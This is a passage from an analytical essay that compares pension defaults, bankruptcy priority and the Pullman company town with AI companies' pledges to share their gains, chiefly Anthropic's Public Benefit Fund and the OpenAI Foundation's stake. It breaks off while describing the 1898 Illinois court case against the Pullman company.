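# What pension defaults teach about corporate promises to share the gains from AI

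## How to judge a promise that falls due decades later

A gain-sharing pledge is a promise by a company or its founder to give part of the wealth earned from artificial intelligence to workers whom AI displaces, or to the public. AI companies have begun to make such pledges. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for example, commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" as one possible use. Most of the money from such pledges, if it comes, will come years from now, so anyone planning, bargaining or making policy around it has to guess how much will arrive.

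American employers have made long-term promises for more than a century, including incomes for life, medical cover in old age and, in company towns, housing and schools. Some paid in full, while others went bankrupt first, rewrote the terms, or sold the business to a buyer that did one or the other. That record is probably the best available evidence of what happens to corporate promises before they fall due.

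### The commitment problem

A firm that hires a machinist at 45 might promise her a pension of $15,000 a year from age 65. The promise costs the firm no cash when she is hired, and it may persuade her to accept a lower wage or turn down another job. Twenty years later, she has done the work and has nothing left to offer in exchange for the $15,000 the firm owes her each year. Managers who care only about profit and face no outside constraint will stop paying. A machinist who foresees this will place no value on the promise and will hold out for higher wages, so a deal that would have suited both sides falls through.

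A promise is hard to believe when whoever makes it will later be better off breaking it. Economists call this the commitment problem. Sutter's *The perils of pensions and prosperity* illustrates it with two people who agree to scratch each other's backs. Whoever goes second can refuse once his own back has been scratched. In small exchanges, the two can take short turns so that neither does much before the other reciprocates. A pension doesn't allow this, because the worker completes her side of the bargain before the firm starts paying the pension.

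MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, modelled employment as a repeated game between a firm and a worker, in which no court can verify how well the worker performs. They showed that both sides can still have reason to keep an unwritten bargain, but only if employment yields a positive surplus, meaning that the two are better off together than apart. A retired machinist produces no surplus for her old firm, though the firm may go on paying her to keep the trust of the people it still employs. That motive weakens as the firm stops hiring and disappears when the firm closes.

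A company that wants people to believe its promise therefore has to bind itself to it. Money and Banking's *Time consistency*, a primer on the same problem in economic policy, explains that a promise alone isn't credible until some institution makes the promiser worse off for breaking it. This matters most when a promise brings its maker an immediate advantage. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the company was preparing a record-breaking sale of shares to the public as reactions to AI grew more negative. The timing isn't evidence of bad faith, but it means the company gains goodwill early and may not bear much of the cost until later, as with the machinist's pension.

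### Pensions and retiree health benefits

The machinist has a defined-benefit pension, which promises a set income for life. If the fund falls short, the employer must make up the difference. The amount usually depends on length of service, pay near the end of a career, and a percentage called the accrual rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Single-Employer Defined Benefit Pension Plans* (2023) gives the example of a worker with 20 years of service, an accrual rate of 1.5% and average pay of $50,000 in her five best years. Her pension is 20 × 0.015 × $50,000 = $15,000 a year, or $1,250 a month. In a defined-contribution plan such as a 401(k), the worker instead has her own account, and her retirement income depends on how much it holds.

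The employer pays into a pension fund each year and the fund invests the money. To decide how much is enough, actuaries calculate what sum, invested today, would grow into each future payment. This is called discounting. The Congressional Research Service works through a benefit of $100 a year for four years, with the first payment four years away and an interest rate of 10%. The promise is worth $238.16 at the start, $261.97 a year later, and $288.17 a year after that. Its value rises because the payments are closer, even though the benefit is the same, so a promise that looked small when the firm made it keeps growing on the books until the firm has to pay. Underfunding is the amount by which the value of the promised benefits exceeds the assets set aside for them.

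*Credible Pensions* (Besley and Prat, 2004) traces the weakness of these plans to how control is divided. The employer sponsors the plan, while trustees look after the fund and owe a duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries. But nobody pays the trustees by results, and they may lack the expertise to challenge an actuary's projections. Where the law bound employers only loosely, a sponsor could underfund its plan and then abandon it. A plan near insolvency also has a reason to make risky investments, since the sponsor gains if they succeed and the pensioners bear much of the loss if they fail. The paper deals largely with Britain, where it estimated British Airways' pension gap at roughly half the company's stock-market value. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires private employers to build up assets to back the pensions they promise.

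ERISA also requires pensions to vest, meaning that at some point the employer can no longer take away a worker's right to the benefit. *Retiree Medical Litigation's Dirty Little Secret* (2009), an article by the law firm Jones Day, explains that this requirement doesn't cover "welfare" plans, the legal category that includes medical benefits. Those benefits vest only if the employer says they do.

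Retiree health benefits are medical insurance that an employer continues to provide after a worker retires. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's leaflet *Can the Retiree Health Benefits Provided By Your Employer Be Cut?*, private employers need not offer them, and federal law lets employers cut them unless they have specifically promised to maintain them. Even then, the plan may contain a reservation-of-rights clause, which lets the employer change or end a benefit. The leaflet's example reserves the right to "modify, revoke, suspend, terminate or change the program" at any time. So the same twenty years of work could leave the machinist with a vested pension but with medical insurance that the firm may cancel a month after retirement.

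### What a recipient can demand

Her $15,000 a year could come to her in any of four legal forms, and her position differs a good deal between them.

If the firm promises a gift, the intended recipient usually cannot demand it, because American courts do not generally enforce a promise for which the promisor receives nothing in return. They make exceptions, mainly where someone has reasonably relied on the promise and, in some states, for pledges to charities. Once the firm has handed over the money, the gift is complete and the firm cannot take it back.

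A contract puts a person who was promised money in a better position, because she gave something in return and can sue if the firm does not pay. But her claim is against the firm, so it is worth only what the firm can pay. It is also subject to the contract's terms, including any clause that lets the firm cancel.

With a trust, the firm transfers assets to trustees, who must use them for the beneficiaries. If the trust is irrevocable, the firm cannot take the assets back, and its creditors normally cannot claim them unless the transfer cheated those creditors. The machinist can take the trustees to court for misusing the money, but she cannot get more from them than the trust holds.

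An insured pension claim has an outside payer behind it as well as the employer. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a US agency, insures private defined-benefit pensions and pays benefits when an employer in financial distress ends an underfunded plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) sets out the limits. The agency covers only vested benefits. For plans that end in 2026, it covers up to $93,477 a year for someone who starts drawing at 65 and $60,760 for someone who starts at 60. It doesn't cover increases that the employer granted in the plan's last year, and it only partly covers those from the four years before. The machinist's pension is far below the ceiling, and most workers in failed single-employer plans have received the full pension they earned.

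Insurance can also make employers more careless. Besley and Prat warned that Britain's new pension insurer, modelled on the PBGC, would make sponsors more tempted to shed their promises. The American system counters this temptation by charging more for underfunded plans. In 2026 an employer pays $111 for each plan member, plus $52 for every $1,000 of underfunding. The second charge is capped at $751 per member, which weakens the deterrent for the worst-funded plans.

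An American pension combines a legally binding plan, a trust fund and government insurance, while an announcement of future giving has none of these unless the company adds them.

### Who gets paid when a company fails

The two main kinds of corporate bankruptcy are Chapter 7 and Chapter 11. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells everything the company owns and distributes the proceeds. In Chapter 11, the company usually keeps operating while it negotiates a plan that rewrites its debts, so the business may survive without keeping its old promises.

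Either way, how much a creditor recovers depends on its rank. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017) lays out the basic order. Secured creditors, who hold a claim on a particular asset such as a factory, come first and are paid from the proceeds of that asset. Priority claims, including certain taxes and wages, come next, followed by general unsecured creditors, who have no specific asset behind their debt, and then shareholders. Under rules summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), a lower rank receives nothing until the rank above has been paid in full, and creditors within a rank share any shortfall in proportion to what they are owed. The parties can agree to a different split in a Chapter 11 plan, but a court cannot force one on a class of creditors that objects.

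Workers' claims get limited priority in bankruptcy. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* ranks wages fourth among ten priority classes and contributions to benefit plans fifth. Both priorities reach back only 180 days, and both are capped at $10,000 per worker before periodic adjustment. Most of what an employer owes for twenty years of service falls outside that window and ranks as an unsecured claim. Even the PBGC has the same standing as other creditors when it pursues a bankrupt employer for a plan's shortfall, and the Congressional Research Service describes its ability to recover assets as limited.

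Suppose a company fails with $100 million in assets. It owes $60 million to secured lenders, $15 million in priority claims and $100 million to unsecured creditors, including $20 million it had contracted to pay into a fund for displaced workers. Once the first two groups are paid, $25 million remains for the $100 million of unsecured debt, so the fund collects $5 million of the $20 million it is owed.

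Now suppose that an investor had bought the company before it failed, using a $20 million loan secured on the company's assets. Only $5 million remains for the unsecured creditors, and the fund collects $1 million, even though the wording of the promise has not changed. This kind of purchase is called a leveraged buyout. In the U.S. Supreme Court's example, the buyer puts up $10 million, borrows $40 million and pledges the target's assets to the lender. Jevic, a transport company, went bankrupt two years after a private equity firm bought it this way.

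A fund that holds the company's own shares ranks even lower in bankruptcy, because shareholders receive nothing until every creditor has been paid in full. A pledge of stock therefore depends on the company surviving, or on the fund being free to sell the shares before the company fails.

### Earned and unearned claims

A large limit of the pension comparison is that pensioners earned their benefits as part of their pay, whereas most people displaced by AI will never have worked for the company that made the promise. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot has usually given its developer nothing that a court would recognize as given in exchange for the promise. She has no years of service that could vest, neither ERISA nor the PBGC protects her, and she cannot strike against the developer. MacLeod and Malcomson's self-enforcing bargains don't help her either, because they depend on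 a working relationship, which she never had with the company.

If employers broke pension promises to workers who had earned them, AI companies are probably more likely to break promises to strangers. This suggests that the pension record makes promises to share the gains from AI look safer than they are.

That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, a defined-benefit pension is a fixed debt, which the employer owes however badly the business does, and it can help push a struggling firm into failure. A pledge of shares or a portion of profits shrinks when the company does badly, so the company has less reason to escape it. Second, an unearned claim can still be strong. The beneficiary of a trust, for example, doesn't have to show that she deserved the money. The lack of an earned right hurts beneficiaries most between the announcement and the transfer of assets, and a donor can choose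 to keep that interval short.

### Six questions to ask of a pledge

Someone who has to judge a pledge, or draft one, can get a long way with six questions.

1. Is anyone owed anything? A pledge may give identifiable people a right to payment, or it may only describe what a company hopes to do.
2. Is there money behind the promise? A right to payment is little use against an empty fund, as workers at the carmaker Studebaker learned in the 1960s.
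3. What happens if the company fails or is sold? The answer turns on the pledge's rank among other debts, and on whether a buyer has to take it over.
4. Can the company change its mind? Reservation-of-rights clauses matter here, and so do phrases such as "at the board's discretion".
5. Can the money be put beyond its reach? A fund that the company owns and controls is easier to redirect than an irrevocable trust with independent trustees.
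6. Who can sue, and for what? "The public" cannot easily walk into a courtroom, and a plaintiff who does get in may win only an order to disclose information.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A company can fully fund a pledge but keep the right to revoke it, or make the pledge irrevocable but give nobody the right to enforce it.

### Putting a number on a promise

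The economist David Friedman, in *Promises, Pensions, Problems*, writing about state employees, holds that the proper value of a pension allows for when the money will come and with what probability. A short formula does both. Let B be the payment, t the number of years until it falls due, h the chance in any one year that the promise fails, and r the yearly discount rate. The value today is

B(1 − h)^t / (1 + r)^t

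The promise survives one year with probability 1 − h, and it has to survive t years in a row, hence the power of t on top. The bottom of the fraction is the ordinary discounting that actuaries use for pensions. Leaving discounting aside, a promise of 100 has these expected values:

| Yearly chance of failure (h) | Due in 10 years | Due in 20 years | Due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 82 | 74 |
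| 2% | 82 | 67 | 55 |
| 5% | 60 | 36 | 21 |
| 10% | 35 | 12 | 4 |

A yearly risk of 5% removes almost four fifths of a promise's value over thirty years. Discounting at 4% a year also reduces the 55 to about 17 and the 21 to about 7. The discount rate should be close to that on a safe investment, because rates on risky corporate debt already include compensation for default and using one would count the same risk twice. It also matters who chose the rate, since a higher one makes any promise look smaller. In 2012, after a period of low interest rates, Congress let pension sponsors discount at rates tied to 25-year averages. The change, which the Congressional Research Service classes as funding relief, lowered the contributions employers had to make without changing the benefits.

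The failure rate h combines two risks: the company may become insolvent, or it may change its mind. Suppose the yearly chance of insolvency is 1% and the yearly chance that a solvent company backs out is 4%. Then h is just under 5%, and 100 due in thirty years is worth about 22 before discounting. Removing the risk of insolvency would raise that only to 29, while removing the company's freedom to back out would raise it to 74. These rates are made up, but pension failures give evidence about the real risk of insolvency, and cuts to retiree health benefits show how often companies that stayed in business changed their minds. For a pledge that pays only if an AI company becomes enormously rich, the risk that the company backs out probably deserves more attention, because such a company is unlikely to be bankrupt and will have a great deal to gain by not paying.

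The formula holds h constant, although the commitment problem suggests that the temptation to back out grows as the payment date approaches. It also assumes that a failed promise pays nothing, when some failed promises pay in part. If recipients recover a fraction q after a failure, the expected payment becomes B[s + (1 − s)q], where s is (1 − h)^t, the chance that the promise survives. With h at 5%, a thirty-year wait and a recovery of 25 cents on the dollar, as in the invented bankruptcy above, the expected payment rises from about 21% of the promised amount to about 41%. A pledge that the company was legally free to drop has a q of 0, while a pension that the PBGC covers in full has a q of 1, so its holder need hardly care about h.

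## What AI companies have promised, and in what legal form

Anthropic and its founders have pledged stock worth roughly $190 billion at late-November 2026 prices, and none of it has a payment date. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit already owns about a quarter of the company. The table sorts the main promises by the stage the money has reached and values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, their closing price on 23 November.

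| Stage | Promise | Size and source | Legal form | Possible recipients | Payment date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being spent | Anthropic's smaller programmes | $400 million from the company | Separate commitments | Local nonprofits, fellows, researchers | Partly under way |
| Being spent | OpenAI Foundation's grants | $1 billion, and $250 million for economic work | Grants by a nonprofit | Outside organisations | Partly under way |
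| Set aside | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million company shares, about $74 billion | Subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns | Undecided | None |
| Set aside | OpenAI Foundation's stake | About 26% of OpenAI | Property of a nonprofit | Undecided beyond broad aims | None |
| Intended, with a written plan | Anthropic's employee match | One or three company shares for each share pledged | Company programme | Charities | Mostly from spring 2027 |
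| Intended | Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of about 1.69 billion shares, about $118 billion | Voluntary, revocable statement | Undecided | None |
| Intended | Elon Musk's promise | One SpaceX share per American child | Public statement | Children | 2027 |
| Proposed | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No amount | Policy paper | The public | None |

### Money being spent

The smallest sums promised are the closest to reaching anyone. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million through 2027, using a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity; the donor gives up the money but still recommends where it goes. The first $500,000, or 1% of the total, went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local recipients.

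In June, Anthropic also pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers in nonprofits to help with the use of AI. It has committed another $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. The three commitments total $400 million, about 0.5% of the paper value of the Public Benefit Fund's shares.

OpenAI's giving comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the Foundation committed $1 billion earlier that year. The Foundation named jobs and economic impact among the areas for that money, so the $1 billion probably overlaps with the $250 million that Siddarth and Zaremba announced on its behalf in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*.

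The $250 million is the nearest thing to a programme for displaced workers that either company's side has funded. Part of it will pay for better measurement of AI's effects on jobs and wages. Another part will support people through the disruption. Siddarth and Zaremba mention help during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance and wider wage-loss insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into lower-paid jobs. They concede that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed. The rest will go to designing and testing ways to give people a lasting claim on economic growth, including public wealth funds like Alaska's and Norway's.

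All of this reaches workers through other organisations, via grants, open calls and partnerships. A translator who has lost her clients might join a pilot the Foundation funds, but she has no claim on the Foundation if the pilot ends or never opens in her city.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Fund on 18 October 2026 and said the 5% contribution was subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later it filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a website built with Anthropic's model Claude, compares the two documents. In the prospectus, Anthropic reports that it has already contributed 846,840,960 shares but doesn't mention a vote. Those shares were 5% of the total at the end of June on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares Anthropic may still have to issue, such as those under employee stock options. A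 private company can collect its stockholders' written consent within days, so the vote may well have taken place.

Anthropic contributed the shares to a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns, so in effect it holds a piece of itself. Its accounts leave the shares out of the number outstanding for as long as the subsidiary has them. Other shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of the business only when the Fund sells the shares or gives them away. Until then, the contribution is much like a promise by Anthropic to issue new shares later.

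This case is somewhat different because the company has fixed a number and put it in a document that investors relied on. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement helps investors "know what they're buying". Shareholders who bought at $83 in November knew that 5% of the company was earmarked for public benefit, so they would have a weaker complaint when that 5% was transferred.

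The number of shares is fixed, so the value of the Fund's holding moves with the stock price. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, reducing the holding from about $94 billion to $74 billion. Turning the shares into cash would also take time. Ritter pointed to two routes, selling shares or collecting dividends if the company ever pays them. The Fund holds 86% as many shares as Anthropic and its stockholders sold in the record-breaking public offering, so it could hardly sell them all at once without pushing down the price.

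Anthropic also has large obligations that rank ahead of its shareholders' claims. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion, about the size of the whole Fund, is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

#### Who decides

Anthropic's board will determine the Fund's allocations and distributions until it approves a governance structure, according to the prospectus passages that Token Runner quotes. Under the same passages, the shares may be donated to a third party "or otherwise sold". Anthropic has promised to publish the governance structure in the coming months.

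So it matters who elects that board. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors, though one of the seats needs an extra approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a single special share owned by the founders' LLC carries 50.1% of that vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose their own successors.

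This arrangement is unusual and counts in the Fund's favour. Most of the directors who could redirect the money were chosen by people who hold no shares in the company, whereas an ordinary employer's board answers to its stockholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But the purpose in its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could spend the entire Fund on medical research and still serve that purpose, and displaced workers would have no board seat from which to object.

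The Fund holds Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. This stock usually converts into voting Class A shares when it passes to an unaffiliated owner, so an independent charity that received the whole holding would gain substantial voting power, though it couldn't outvote the founders' special share.

#### The further 2%

In its October announcement, Anthropic said the board could add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value. The prospectus sets a more exact test based on the share price, starting from the $83 public offering price. The first three thresholds are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. A brief spike can't trigger a contribution, because the stock has to close above a threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Its average over the ten days before the new shares are issued also has to be above the threshold.

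At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which implies some 18 billion shares. A 2% contribution at the first threshold, $124.50 a share, would be about 360 million shares, worth $45 billion. Passing that threshold gives nobody a right to anything, because the seven-member board "may, in its discretion" make the contribution or decline to.

The design does suit people displaced by AI in one way, because the pledge could be largest when they need it most. If AI makes Anthropic much richer, the Fund's percentage can grow along with the value of each share. Anthropic contrasts this with the escalating stock awards that technology companies commonly give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead.

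#### Why an LLC, and what critics replied

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, partly agreed when he spoke to Pollard and Grantham-Philips. He said an LLC can pay individuals in ways that a tax-exempt charity can't, though this puts the company in a "gray area" as to how the public benefits. American charities do make hardship payments to individuals, but the payments have to serve a charitable purpose such as relieving need, so a laid-off lawyer with savings might not qualify. If Anthropic means to compensate people for lost work whether or not they are in need, it has a sound reason to avoid the charitable form.

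That freedom also means that no rule forces the LLC to pay money out. A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which on $74 billion would be about $3.7 billion. An LLC has no minimum, so it can keep paying nothing, and it has to disclose less. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction for the contribution only when shares move to a public charity, which probably gives it a mild reason to prefer charities over direct payments to workers.

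Mittendorf concluded that the announcement showed "an intention to do things in the future" more than any present act. The prospectus, published later, partly resolves this criticism because a named entity now holds the shares, but his point about timing still stands. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment and urged the company to support effective nonprofits that already exist, but he found the plan too abstract to judge. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, was harsher, accusing Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. The documents support his charge about control, but the one about disclosure will be easier to assess once the promised governance terms are published.

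Buchanan's complaint about abstraction matters in practice because what each person would get from the Fund depends almost entirely on how many people are eligible. Its $74 billion would come to $74,000 each for a million displaced workers, or a single payment of about $220 for each of the 340 million or so Americans.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

When OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the Foundation received a stake of roughly 26%, which OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation's legal position is stronger than that of Anthropic's Fund. It owns the shares and, as a nonprofit, must use them for its charitable purpose, so OpenAI's managers can't take them back by passing a resolution. The Foundation and the company are less separate in practice than in law, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the reorganisation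 took effect.

The Foundation decides how much to give out, and when. At the reorganisation it announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI risks, but gave no timetable. The $1 billion for 2026 is less than 1% of its stake at the 2025 value. If the 5% rule for private foundations applied to an endowment of that size, the Foundation would have to pay out at least $6.5 billion a year. A foundation with almost all its wealth in one unlisted company can't easily raise that much, but OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which should make selling shares easier.

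### Statements of intent

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal holdings. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted about 1.69 billion shares among them and valued the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the company's last private funding round. At the public offering price, the same shares were worth about $112 billion.

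In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the pledge as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that bind nobody. The timing, amounts and recipients are still open, and the founders might give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. They can't sell most of their shares yet. Canelakes reports that they face a lockup, a period after a public offering when insiders may not sell, of up to 365 days from 18 November, with some shares eligible for release about halfway through.

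Founders often keep their stock because they would lose control of the company without it. Anthropic's founders have largely removed that obstacle to giving it away. Sataua notes that each founder stays in the LLC that holds the controlling share by keeping just 2% of the Class A stock he or she had at the offering. A founder could therefore give away 98% and still help to cast 50.1% of the general vote, so keeping the pledge would take away very little of the founders' power, though it would cost them money. The pledge is still a promise by seven individuals, any of whom could change their mind, divorce or fall out with the others over the coming decades.

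About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged some of their shares to charity through its employee programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. An early employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore directs 4,000 to charity, worth about $350,000 at the 23 November price. The company files the plan's terms with regulators and recorded $541 million in matching expenses for 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. The programme would be harder to abandon than the founders' pledge, because employees have given up shares in reliance on it.

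Anthropic says that the Fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme together dedicate "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good. The Fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 8%, which leaves about 7% for employees and the match, though "roughly" could hide a couple of points either way. The founders' pledge, the largest of the three by this estimate, has no legal force. Most of the employee shares can't move until spring 2027. Those that go into donor-advised funds may take longer to reach charities, because such funds have no annual payout requirement. The donors who advise them may also care more about malaria or animal welfare than about people who lose work to AI.

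Elon Musk said he would give one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). He would need about 73 million shares, one for each person under 18 in the United States. Unlike the Anthropic pledges, this promise specifies its recipients and a year, so anyone will be able to check at the end of 2027 whether the shares arrived. But it is only a promised gift, so a child who receives nothing will probably have no legal remedy.

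### A proposal for governments

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a Public Wealth Fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they own investments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing equity in AI companies with the public.

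OpenAI has not offered a number of shares or a sum of money for such a fund. The fund would require legislation, which would set how much OpenAI and its competitors contribute. A public fund could do better for displaced workers than any corporate pledge, because it could draw on the whole industry and give citizens a right to payment. But the proposal is almost no evidence of what OpenAI itself will pay, because a company could publish the same paper whether it sincerely favoured a tax on its industry or expected the tax never to pass.

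### How the companies treated earlier promises

OpenAI once had a gain-sharing pledge built into its structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. OpenAI argued that success might create far more wealth than it would owe its investors, and that the excess should serve humanity. The cap resembled the Windfall Clause, a later proposal for AI firms to commit in advance to giving away part of any extreme profits, but OpenAI had put its cap into its agreements with investors.

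*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its cap on investors' returns so that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. The 2025 reorganisation removed the cap altogether and gave investors ordinary shares.

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping its capped-profit structure. In late 2024, it said that investors providing as much money as it now needed wanted conventional equity. In May 2025, Altman told employees that the structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did with several strong competitors.

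The nonprofit got its 26% in the exchange, so OpenAI traded the old promise for a new one. The two pay off in very different circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the investors' caps add up to $200 billion. The nonprofit's share of OpenAI's total lifetime payouts would be as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Total payouts | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
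|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 39 |
| 270 | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 1,300 |

The stake is worth more than what the nonprofit gave up for it if OpenAI is a moderate success, but much less if OpenAI becomes one of the richest companies in history. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to further shares, which takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant narrows the gap in the bottom rows by an amount OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Still, people who lost their jobs to AI would need help most in a world like the bottom row, where the swap reduced the public's share. The nonprofit's board agreed to the swap after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions.

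Anthropic broke a promise about safety. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. No outsider had a contract to enforce, so Anthropic could make the change by issuing a new version of the policy.

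The two cases stand out because the companies changed course, so they can't provide a yearly failure rate for the formula above. Some promises have held. Anthropic said in 2023 that an independent trust would eventually elect most of its board. Zinner confirms that the trust has had the right to fill four of the seven seats since February 2026 and kept that right through the public offering.

Both companies said that competitors had changed the consequences of keeping the promise, and neither claimed that it could no longer afford to keep it. Competition affects a pledge of shares less directly than a promise to pause, because giving away stock doesn't slow the training of a model. It would affect a pledge of shares if the company needed to raise more money and investors objected to giving up another 2%.

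## Is anyone owed anything? Company towns and employer welfare schemes

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet demand money from its Public Benefit Fund, and its founders may withdraw their pledges at any time. Between about 1880 and the 1930s, many American employers similarly built houses and libraries for their workers, shared profits with them and paid them pensions, usually without giving anyone a right to these benefits. Historians call this practice welfare capitalism.

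### Pullman

George Pullman's company built and ran railway sleeping cars. In 1880 it bought 500 acres near Chicago and built a factory, a hotel, churches, an arcade and brick housing for its workers, according to *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, part of the United States Strike Commission's inquiry into the later strike there. The town had sewers, parks and flower beds, and the company owned and rented out all of its roughly 2,200 homes.

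In *The Strike at Pullman*, Pullman and Wickes gave the commission the company's side. Pullman had wanted housing good enough to attract the best mechanics, in a place that would "exclude all baneful influences". He refused to sell lots in the town because buyers might have let those influences in, but workers could buy homes nearby, and 563 shop employees had done so. He set the rents to earn 6% a year on the investment but never earned that much. The commission heard few objections to the period before June 1893, during which the company paid good wages and its rents caused no complaint.

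Then a depression hit and railways stopped ordering cars. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* found that the company cut wages by about 25% on average between September 1893 and May 1894, but didn't reduce rents or the salaries of officers, managers or superintendents. The commission judged the rents 20 to 25% higher than those for similar housing in Chicago and nearby towns, leaving aside the parks and sanitation.

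Reduced hours made rent even harder to afford. The average shop worker had earned $613.86 in the year to July 1893, so rent of $9 a month would have taken about 18% of his pay. A worker named Coombs, who could get little more than half the usual hours, earned $345.68 in the year to April 1894, so the same rent would have taken 31% of his pay.

According to the United States Strike Commission's *Pullman Company's Statement*, Pullman told a committee of workers that jobs and housing were "in no way tied together" and that the homes returned only 3.82%. His point about the return was fair, and only a third of the shop workers were his tenants. But the commission found that tenants were afraid to move out because they believed the company favoured its own tenants when work was short. They had no right to a lower rent when their wages fell, and they couldn't buy the houses they lived in.

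In March 1894 many of Pullman's workers joined the American Railway Union, and on 10 May they voted to strike. The company laid off the 600 who hadn't joined the strike and kept its shops closed until August. A Chicago civic group and the union both proposed arbitration, but the company refused, saying its losses were a matter of fact and left nothing to arbitrate. Union members across the country then refused to work on trains that carried Pullman cars. President Cleveland sent in the army to get the mail moving, and a federal court jailed the union's leader, Eugene Debs, for ignoring an injunction.

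The United States Strike Commission's *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* estimated that about 3,100 Pullman employees lost at least $350,000 in wages, or about $113 each. Railway workers around Chicago lost almost $1.4 million more. Afterwards the company made job applicants leave the union, according to the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*. Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* includes the commission's conclusions, which urged employers to recognise unions, consult their workers and give reasons when they cut pay, but did not bind Pullman.

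#### Why Pullman took work at a loss

Pullman's defenders could point out that the company had kept people employed while losing money on their work. Thomas Wickes, its second vice-president, testified that between August 1893 and May 1894 the company took contracts at a net loss of $52,069, or nearly 4% of what the work cost, before counting interest or wear on the machinery. With these orders the company increased its workforce at the shops from 1,100 to nearly 3,300.

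The commission accepted that the company had kept going but thought it had done so mainly for its own benefit. An idle factory rusts and loses its skilled workers, and competitors take its customers. Pullman's tenants also needed wages to pay him rent. The company could easily afford the loss on the contracts. It had almost $25 million in undivided profits, and it raised its dividends from $2.52 million to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894, an increase about seven times as large as that loss. Its wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million over the same year, partly because the strike had closed the shops.

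An employer may well keep paying through a bad year even if nobody can force it to, provided it expects to need the same workers later. MacLeod and Malcomson modelled self-enforcing bargains of this kind.

#### The 1898 ruling

The attorney general of Illinois sued the company for exceeding the powers in its charter, which allowed it to make railway cars and to own whatever land that business required. A lower court largely sided with the company. The company then argued before the state's Supreme Court that it had needed to build a town because good workmen would not come to a site without homes, schools and shops.

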